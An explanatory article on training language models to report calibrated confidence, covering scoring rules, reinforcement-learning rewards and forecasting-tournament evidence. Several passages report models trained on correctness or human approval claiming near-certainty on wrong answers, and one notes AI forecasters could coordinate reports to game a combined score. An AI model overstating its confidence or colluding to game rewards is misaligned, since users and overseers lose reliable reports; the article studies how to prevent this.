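# Rewarding honest uncertainty in AI systems: lessons from forecaster scoring and forecasting tournaments

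## Why ordinary training rewards confident answers

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. Rewarding honest uncertainty means training a model to give each answer or forecast a probability that users can rely on. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a formula for scoring probability forecasts in 1950. Forecasting tournaments, in which people put probabilities on future events, have since shown which scoring schemes encourage honest estimates and which encourage exaggeration. AI developers face the same choice of scheme when they decide what reward a model's training will maximise. Two common rewards, one for correct answers and one for human approval, both favour a model that sounds sure.

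### Calibration, resolution and two kinds of uncertainty

A model's stated confidence is the probability it writes in its output that its answer is correct or that an event will happen. Forecasters are calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability prove true, and likewise for other probabilities. Resolution is how well their probabilities distinguish events that happen from events that don't. The table shows three invented forecasters who each gave a chance of rain for the same ten days, five of which were wet.

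| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Wet days | Actual frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| Ben | 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0 |
| Ben | 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| Cleo | 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points |
| Cleo | 0% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 20 points |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts have no resolution: she gives the same chance of rain every day, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Ben is as well calibrated as Ada and also distinguishes wet days from dry ones fairly well. Cleo sorts the days exactly as Ben does, but she claims certainty when 80% confidence would have been right.

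Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the last column into one number. It groups forecasts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual frequency in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of all forecasts:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |actual frequency − average confidence|

Ada and Ben both score 0. Cleo scores ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.20, which some papers write as 20. A low ECE, even a perfect score like Ada's, does not show that a forecaster knows anything. Ten days are also far too few for a real test; evaluations of language models use hundreds or thousands of questions.

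Researchers can also measure a language model's confidence without asking for it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to "B" can serve as its confidence in B. This probability can differ considerably from the confidence the model states in words. Some of the experiments below use token probabilities, and others use stated confidence.

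A probability of 60% may reflect ignorance or chance. Anyone can look up the capital of Mauritania, so a model that puts 60% on Nouakchott lacks knowledge. The next roll of a die, however, hasn't been decided yet. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric; a psychological review, *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, draws much the same line between subjective and objective uncertainty. The distinction matters for the design of rewards. "I don't know" is a sensible reply to a question that someone else could answer, and more study may turn the 60% into 99%. For the die, one in six is the best number anyone can give, and a forecaster who declines to give it withholds useful information. Uncertainty about exam-style questions is epistemic. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that once a model has written its answer,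 the answer is already right or wrong, so any probability between 0% and 100% reflects the model's limits.

### Reward for correct answers only

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for a prompt. A program or a second model gives each output a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

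Suppose the model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, while writing "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still have the higher expected score if the chance were 3%.

The widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) shows how this scoring trains a model to guess. GRPO compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. Suppose a group of twenty contains ten guesses, three of them right, and ten admissions of ignorance. The average reward is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15. Each right guess is 0.85 above the average, while each wrong guess and each "I don't know" is 0.15 below it. These differences add up to +1.5 for the guesses and −1.5 for the admissions, so the update makes guessing more probable. Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose changing the grading so that a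 wrong guess no longer scores the same as an honest "I don't know".

If the model also states a confidence, its expected reward is still the chance that its answer is right, regardless of the confidence it states. "Certainly Nouakchott" and "Nouakchott, at a guess" receive the same reward. Strictly speaking, rewarding only correctness gives the model no reason to overstate its confidence, so one might expect the stated numbers to stay roughly the same during training.

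Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, using a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy on such questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence also has an ECE of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before, 53.9% after) and ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46, which is again what constant 100% confidence would produce. The trained model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. These results suggest that the model claimed near-certainty on almost everything, although its training had never asked it to state a confidence.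 Adding a confidence term to the reward repaired much of the damage.

The reward does push token probabilities toward overconfidence. If answer B is right with probability 0.7 and answer A with probability 0.3, a model that picks B with probability p and A otherwise has an expected reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1. A model that maximizes this reward therefore always picks B, so it assigns B a token probability of 100% even though B has only a 70% chance of being right.

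### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the developer shows the model a question with its right answer, and training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. In the case just described, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.7, so training pulls the token probability towards the true frequency.

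Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared the two methods on three sizes of the open model Qwen3 in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They trained each on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and used the token probability of the final answer as the model's confidence. Each cell shows accuracy in percent, then ECE on the 0–100 scale.

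| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised training did, but it left most of the calibration error. For the smallest model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points while accuracy rose by 6.2, roughly what we would expect if the model's confidence stayed the same and it was right more often. Supervised training gave better calibration, including on question sets outside the training data.

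Reinforcement learning did not create the overconfidence, since the models were already badly overconfident before it began. To find out why it failed to remove the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 outputs per question from the models before reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, at least 97.6% of the outputs put more than 0.99 on the final answer, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, and these models produced almost no less confident answers. The researchers then replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer. In more than nine cases out of ten, the model switched to that answer, and it gave the new answer a probability near 1 as well. By the time the model writes "B", its reasoning has already settled the answer, so the token probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to B.

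That finding also limits the comparison. The reward was not the only difference between the models, because those trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before answering and the supervised ones did not. A model can also give its answer a token probability near 1 and still write "about 60%" on the next line. But other papers also report the wider pattern. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same overconfidence in wrong answers after training on correctness, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still counts it among the common faults of reasoning models.

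### Reward for human approval

Many requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. Developers handle these with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Training therefore rewards whatever people like in an answer, including its tone.

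Psychologists had found well before chatbots that people will pay for confidence. Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009), a repost of a New Scientist report, describes an experiment in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they could buy advice from one of four advisers. Before choosing, they saw how confident each adviser was, but not what the adviser had guessed. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, report that advisers in such experiments were overconfident, that overconfidence helped them sell their advice, and that competition between advisers increased it.

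People are less likely to trust confident but wrong advisers when they can see the results. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, gave 184 people advice on estimating weights from photographs. The fictional advisers had an average confidence of either 95% or 30%, and were either right or wrong five times in a row. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph, and they gave the confident but wrong adviser low ratings. In a second study, feedback was missing or cost money. Confident advisers were then more influential whether or not they were accurate, and the more confident the adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the adviser's record. Someone comparing two chatbot answers on an unfamiliar subject often has no easy way to check them either.

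How advisers express doubt also matters. Across eleven studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people marked advisers down for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a numerical probability. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one qualification people disliked was "probably". These findings are encouraging for anyone who wants models to state confidence as a number.

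The preference data that developers use show a similar dislike of hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched several public collections and found hedges in 5.02% of the responses that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected responses. These differences are small, but a reward model trained on such data gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Plain statements also convey confidence. In a small experiment by the same researchers, participants relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

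In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested numerical rather than verbal confidence. They made two copies of each response, added a random confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other, and had reward models score both. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a better score, even when human raters had rejected the response. Chatbots trained on human preferences mostly stated confidences near the top of the scale, while their predecessors had used a wider range. The effect on calibration varied. For one model answering without written reasoning, expected calibration error rose from 0.86 to 0.88 on school mathematics but fell from 0.21 to 0.17 on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy had improved.

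The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, most of them close to the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge preceded the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy in identifying that answer fell by 22.6% on average.

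OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the overall effect widely known with two plots showing that the model was well calibrated before this later training and visibly less so after it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same effect in six recent open models, again using token probabilities. Training the models to follow instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. For Gemma 3 (4B) in its ordinary chat format, ECE rose from 6% to 42%. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from a user.

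Instruction training usually combines supervised examples with human preferences, so averages like these don't show which of the two harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the two for one family of models, built on the open model Mistral-7B. The original model and the version trained only on supervised examples were better calibrated than the version trained further on human preferences, which was significantly miscalibrated.

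## Choosing a rule for scoring probabilities

A developer who wants a model to report its confidence honestly has to make the reward depend on the probability the model states. A scoring rule does this by calculating a score from that probability and the outcome. Some of the most obvious rules encourage the model to exaggerate its confidence.

### Squared error and absolute error

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but may report any probability r. A scoring rule is proper if reporting r = p gives the best expected score, whatever p is, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) credit the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

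The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome: (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Lower is better, so training uses its negative as the reward. The proof that it is strictly proper takes one line of algebra:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only (r − p)², which is zero for an honest report and positive for any other. An honest forecaster still has an expected loss of p(1 − p), because they don't know what will happen.

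Absolute error is simpler, but it can reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected error is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r, which is linear in r. When p is above one half, the expected error keeps falling until r = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. The table shows what a forecaster who believes 0.7 can expect from four different reports, and includes two other strictly proper rules, the log and spherical scores.

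| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Spherical score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.707 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | −0.61 | 0.762 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.76 | 0.729 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

The same flaw appears when there are more than two outcomes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is paid the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, an honest report earns her 0.54 on average, while reporting "100% sun" earns her 0.70.

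Researchers still mistake linear rules for proper ones. *REHEARSE* (2025) presents a method that gives a language model a scored practice game before it states its confidence, and compares the log score with a "symmetric linear" rule that it describes as strictly proper. Under the linear rule, on a question with k possible answers, a model that states confidence c gains c − 1/k if it is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score is (2p − 1)(c − 1/k). With four options and a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.18 on average and stating 1 earns 0.30. The two rules led to similar calibration in the experiment, with an average difference in expected calibration error of 0.011, probably because the scores were part of the model's practice record and the model was not trained to maximise them. The paper concludes that other teams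 can use whichever rule is easier to build, but as a training reward, the linear rule would teach the model to claim certainty whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. The zero-one score applies the correctness-only reward to a forecast, giving 1 point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 otherwise. No other report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 earns just as much by reporting 0.51 or 0.99.

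### The log and spherical scores

The log score is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), has slope p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p. When there are several possible outcomes, the log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the one that happened. Neyman notes that no other proper rule has this property, apart from changes of scale. The Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes.

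The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by the length of the forecast vector, √(r² + (1 − r)²). We can see why it rewards honest reports by drawing the belief as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow from the origin to (r, 1 − r). The expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. This score is highest when the arrows point in the same direction, which happens only when r = p.

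### One convex curve behind each rule

These three rules have a common construction. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p. For the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a shallow bowl that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. The mathematician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that a strictly proper rule always gives a strictly convex curve, one that bends upward everywhere, and that every such curve gives a strictly proper rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result from an earlier version by McCarthy in 1956 to the complete one by Gneiting and Raftery. For a yes-or-no event, the scores are:

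- if the event happens: G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
- if it doesn't: G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. The tangent to the curve at the reported probability gives both possible scores. Its height at p = 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the score if it doesn't. For a report of 0.7 under the Brier reward, the curve is at −0.21 and its slope is 0.4. The tangent's height is therefore −0.21 + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.09 at p = 1 and −0.21 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.49 at p = 0. These equal the Brier rewards, −(1 − 0.7)² and −0.7².

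The picture also shows why honest reports get the best expected score. A forecaster who believes p but reports r can expect a score equal to the height, at p, of the tangent drawn at r. A curve that bends upward lies above each tangent except where they touch, so reporting p gives the highest expected score. The vertical gap between curve and tangent at p is the expected score lost by misreporting. For the Brier score this gap is (r − p)². For the log score it is p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

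Designers can therefore choose where accuracy should matter most. The cost of a small misreport near p is proportional to G″(p), the curvature there. Curvature is the same everywhere for the Brier score. For the spherical score it is nearly three times as high at 0.5 as at 0 or 1. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit towards both ends. (One can also build every proper rule by mixing simple answer-or-abstain bets, with the curvature as the weight on each threshold.)

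### Near certainty

The table below gives the extra expected loss from overstating a belief.

| Belief | Report | Brier | Spherical | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.00008 | 0.00004 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.00010 | 0.00005 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.00010 | 0.00005 | infinite |

The log score's penalty is about three times the Brier score's in the first row and about 170 times in the second. Someone who uses a model's answers may care a great deal whether the model is wrong once in a hundred times or once in a thousand, but training on the Brier score gives the model almost no incentive to distinguish between them.

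The difference is larger still for rare and severe events. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year but reports 1 in 100,000. This misreport adds about 0.000001 to the expected penalty under the Brier score and 0.0036 under the log score. Neyman recommends the log score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

The Brier score has the advantage of being bounded, since a single forecast can lose at most 1 point. The log score has no lower limit, and if an event happens after the model gave it probability 0, the model's average score becomes minus infinity. Even without zeros, surprises have a very large influence on training with the log score. Suppose two sampled forecasts give an event 1% and 0.1%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores differ by 0.018 and their log scores by 2.3. The larger difference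 helps training if the event really happened, but harms it if somebody recorded the outcome wrongly. Boundedness also matters when a developer adds a reward for correct answers. Damani and colleagues show that with the log score, the combined reward can fall as an answer's chance of being right rises.

Developers who use the log score usually limit the penalty for confident errors by clipping, which means treating any report beyond some limit as if it were at the limit. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) clipped all reports to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst log score was about −6.9. Clipping at 0.001 removes the incentive to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, though rewarding such distinctions is the reason to choose the log score. A lower limit would restore the incentive, but it would not supply the evidence a model needs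 to learn the distinction. The researchers trained on 7,076 questions, and a set of that size would probably contain no example of a 1-in-100,000 event happening.

Their study is the most direct test of whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the reward. Besides the three classic rules, they tried two from the beta family, whose parameters set where the curvature lies. Beta(8,8) concentrates the curvature around 50%, and Beta(2,8) puts most of it at low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%. They tested on 965 new questions, sampling five forecasts for each.

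| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Average output length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the forecasts, and four of them gave similar Brier scores. Beta(8,8) did worst and left most of the calibration error in place, probably because its curvature is so low at low probabilities. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so many good forecasts were low, and the curvature of Beta(8,8) at 0.1 is less than a thousandth of its curvature at 0.5. Beta(2,8) suits questions like these better, but it wouldn't help with the dam, because below about 1.5% its curvature is lower than that of an equally scaled Brier score.

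The researchers then repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The log-trained models did slightly better on average even on the Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, but the ranges overlapped. Average ECE was 0.043 for log and 0.066 for Brier. A statistical model of the errors showed a more consistent difference. The Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes but also more random scatter. That might favour Brier for a system that averages many forecasts and log for one that acts on a single forecast. The study used only one base model and one set of questions, so it can't show that either rule is better in general. For ordinary questions, the Brier score is a reasonable default because it is bounded and easy to combine with other rewards. When small probabilities matter, there is a strong case for the log score, provided the clipping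 limit is well below those probabilities.

### What properness assumes

Properness concerns expected scores, so its guarantee of honesty holds only for forecasters who try to maximise their expected score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) states this assumption explicitly, saying that the theory treats the forecaster as an expected-utility maximiser, with the score as the utility. But people often dislike risk. Suppose a forecaster receives 1 dollar minus the Brier score and values money by its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the last. If they believe the probability is 0.7, their best report is about 0.65, because moving towards 0.5 narrows the gap between the payments for the two outcomes.

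Reinforcement learning fits the assumption better in one respect, since it is designed to maximise average reward. But the score may be only part of the reward. Suppose a reward model that favours confident answers adds 0.2 × r to the Brier reward. The best report is then p + 0.1, so a belief of 0.7 is reported as 0.8 and a belief of 0.99 as 1. With the same bonus added to the log score, the best reports are about 0.74 and 0.992. The log score is harder to distort near certainty because its penalties are steep there.

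The training algorithm can also make a proper rule improper. Adding a constant to the score or multiplying it by a positive constant does not change the best report, but dividing it by a quantity that depends on the outcome can. Meteorologists use skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement on a reference, such as the historical frequency, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, though, the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

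Similarly, standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model samples the forecasts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for an event whose probability is 0.3. The table shows the expected training signal for each forecast under the Brier reward.

| Sampled forecast | Average subtracted only | Also divided by standard deviation |
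|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.003 | +0.43 |
| 0.3 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.4 | −0.003 | −0.54 |

Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards makes training favour 0.2, which is too extreme, instead of the honest forecast. The rewards vary more within the group when the event happens than when it doesn't, so the division reduces the less likely outcome's effect on training. When a group's forecasts are close together, the result is almost the same as using absolute error. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. They also dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, since it would have made the model trade forecast quality against staying close to its old behaviour.

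Properness also assumes that the forecast cannot change the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses the term "strictly proper" only when this assumption holds.

The forecaster must also receive a score on every question. If people can choose their questions, they can improve their average by choosing easy ones. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.0475 on a question with a belief of 0.95 and 0.24 on one with a belief of 0.6, so skipping the second kind improves the average without any added skill. Averages are therefore directly comparable only when they cover the same questions. The problem is worse in training because the Brier reward is never above zero, so a model that received zero for an unreadable answer would do best by never giving a readable one. Turtel and colleagues gave unreadable answers −1 under the Brier reward and −8 under the log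 reward, which is at least as bad as the reward for the worst readable forecast.

Finally, the theory considers forecasters one at a time, but a group can gain by coordinating its reports. Suppose three people believe that the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. If each reports honestly, their Brier scores add up to 0.62 if it rains and 1.22 if it doesn't. If they all report 60%, the totals fall to 0.48 and 1.08. Lower scores are better, so the group gains 0.14 in either case and can share the profit. As Neyman explains, every proper scoring rule allows such a deal whenever forecasters disagree, as long as each person's payment depends only on that person's own report. Neyman's thesis also constructs payments that prevent these deals by making each forecaster's reward depend on the others' reports. The same risk would arise with several AI forecasters trained on their combined score.

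### Paying for research

An honest forecaster may still have little incentive to do research. Under any strictly proper rule, research that might change the forecast improves the expected score, but the improvement can be tiny. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5, and an hour of reading will move the belief to either 0.6 or 0.4. The expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.24, a gain of 0.01. But a single forecast of 0.6 scores either 0.16 or 0.36 depending on the outcome, a difference twenty times as large as the expected gain from reading. A model in training would therefore need many examples to learn that the reading had helped.

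In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper rule that rewards research most when scores must stay between 0 and 1. They assume that the forecaster either does the research or doesn't. The best rule has a V-shaped curve with its point at the forecaster's starting belief. In the example, this rule gives 1 point for being on the right side of 0.5. Research then raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.6, ten times the gain under the Brier score.

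That rule is the zero-one score, so the rule that most rewards effort here gives the forecaster no incentive to report the right level of confidence. Li and colleagues point out that adding a very small amount of a strictly proper rule restores the incentive for honesty while barely weakening the incentive for effort. The V-shaped rule also requires the designer to know the starting belief. If the designer doesn't know it, the Brier score is a fair compromise, because its worst-case reward for research is within a factor of 32 of what any single rule could guarantee.

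With several questions, averaging the scores can weaken the incentive further. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 on each of ten yes-or-no questions, and research has a one-in-ten chance of revealing each answer. Under an average of ten zero-one scores, the research raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.55. If the forecaster may instead choose, after the research, which one question counts, the expected score rises to 0.83, because the research has a 65% chance of revealing at least one answer. Li and colleagues propose rules of this kind for students who grade one another's work, but the designer learns little about the other nine questions. Later papers by Hartline and co-authors extend the approach to two other cases. When forecasters can work on each task separately, a good rule may require several correct predictions. When forecasters differ in how burdensome they find the work, and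 only they know how much, they can choose from a menu of V-shaped rules.

Research often comes in small steps, and there a V-shaped rule works less well. Once the belief has moved well away from the point of the V, further study pays nothing unless it might move the belief back across. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) study this situation with a coin whose chance of heads could equally be anything from 0 to 1. The forecaster can flip it as often as they like today, paying a fixed cost c for each flip, and then predicts one flip tomorrow. After n flips with k heads, the forecaster's belief is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The forecaster stops when another flip would cost more than the expected improvement in score. When flips are cheap, the number of flips is close to

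√(p(1 − p)G″(p) ÷ 2c)

The curvature G″(p) therefore determines both how much score the forecaster loses by misreporting and how much they gain from research. Under the log score, p(1 − p)G″(p) equals 1, so the forecaster flips every coin about equally often. Under the Brier score, the forecaster flips a coin that lands heads 99% of the time only about a fifth as often as a fair one.

To compare rules fairly, the researchers scaled them so that a forecaster who knew the coin's bias exactly would expect 1 point and one who knew nothing would expect 0. When flips were cheap, the average absolute error exceeded the lowest achievable by 3% under the log score, 10% under the Brier score and 17% under the spherical score. The ranking changes if large errors count much more than small ones: when the measure is the sixteenth power of the error, the Brier score is almost optimal and the log score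 is slightly worse.

Increasing the reward for accuracy brings quickly diminishing returns. In this model, the average error is proportional to the fourth root of the cost per flip, so halving the error takes a reward sixteen times as large.

For a language model, research means longer reasoning or more searches. The news-forecasting experiment provides no evidence that longer reasoning helped by itself. The model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote the longest outputs and made the worst forecasts of the five. However, that reward didn't penalize tokens, so it didn't test the trade-off in these theories. A developer who does penalize tokens or searches needs to check that the expected improvement in score exceeds the penalty, because otherwise the model may learn to give an honest 50% after little research.

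## How forecasting tournaments made people better calibrated

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, but an honest forecaster can still be overconfident. Much of the evidence on correcting this comes from tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university-based groups recruited forecasters and competed to give the most accurate probabilities for the same world events. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project beat a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. After the second year, IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

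### Questions, daily scores and random assignment

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required them to have a bachelor's degree. Most volunteers were American men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Those who answered enough questions received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. Leaderboards showed who had the best scores.

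IARPA chose questions with clear criteria for settling them, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. It tried to avoid events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions over three years. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time.

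The project used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for all the possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the Brier score defined earlier, so it runs from 0 to 2. Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the project scored it every day and averaged the results, which rewarded people for reacting to news early. Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event happens. Someone who gives 60% for five days and 90% for the next five scores 0.32 a day and then 0.02, for an average of 0.17, which is better than the 0.32 they would have averaged by staying at 60%.

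Forecasters chose their own questions, so they might have picked the easy ones. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) explains that anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the people in the same condition who had answered it. Forecasters also received that average for the days before their first forecast, so they had a reason to answer wherever they expected to beat it. The researchers left these filled-in scores out of their analyses and compared forecasters with others on the same question.

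In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25. Another group traded in prediction markets. Within each condition, only some people received training. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.

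Everyone received scores, so these experiments can't show how much the scoring helped. They measure what training and teamwork added for people who were already practising on scored questions. Reinforcement learning also provides scored practice, and much more of it. It doesn't need leaderboards or gift certificates, because the training algorithm uses the score directly.

### Training and teamwork

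Moore and colleagues took the outcome each forecaster considered most likely and compared the average probability given to it with how often it happened. The gap is a simple measure of overconfidence. (Rounding explains the small mismatches in the table.)

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
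| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, mostly by making them less confident and partly by making them right more often. Teams were right more often than individuals, but the effect of teamwork on overconfidence is less certain because untrained teams and untrained individuals did not differ significantly in how overconfident they were.

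These averages hide overconfidence at the top of the scale. Forecasters claimed certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those forecasts came true 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. On a yes-or-no question, claiming 100% when the true probability is 84% worsens the expected score by only about 0.05 on the 0-to-2 scale.

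The training course was short, but its effects lasted. Atanasov and colleagues estimated that it improved accuracy by roughly 8–10% in each of the four seasons. In the last year, trained forecasters marked which lessons they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that drew on the record of similar events were more accurate than average, but lessons in political science showed no such benefit. A developer can put the same advice into a prompt or worked examples, though a model already trained on a lot of text about base rates may gain less from it than the volunteers did.

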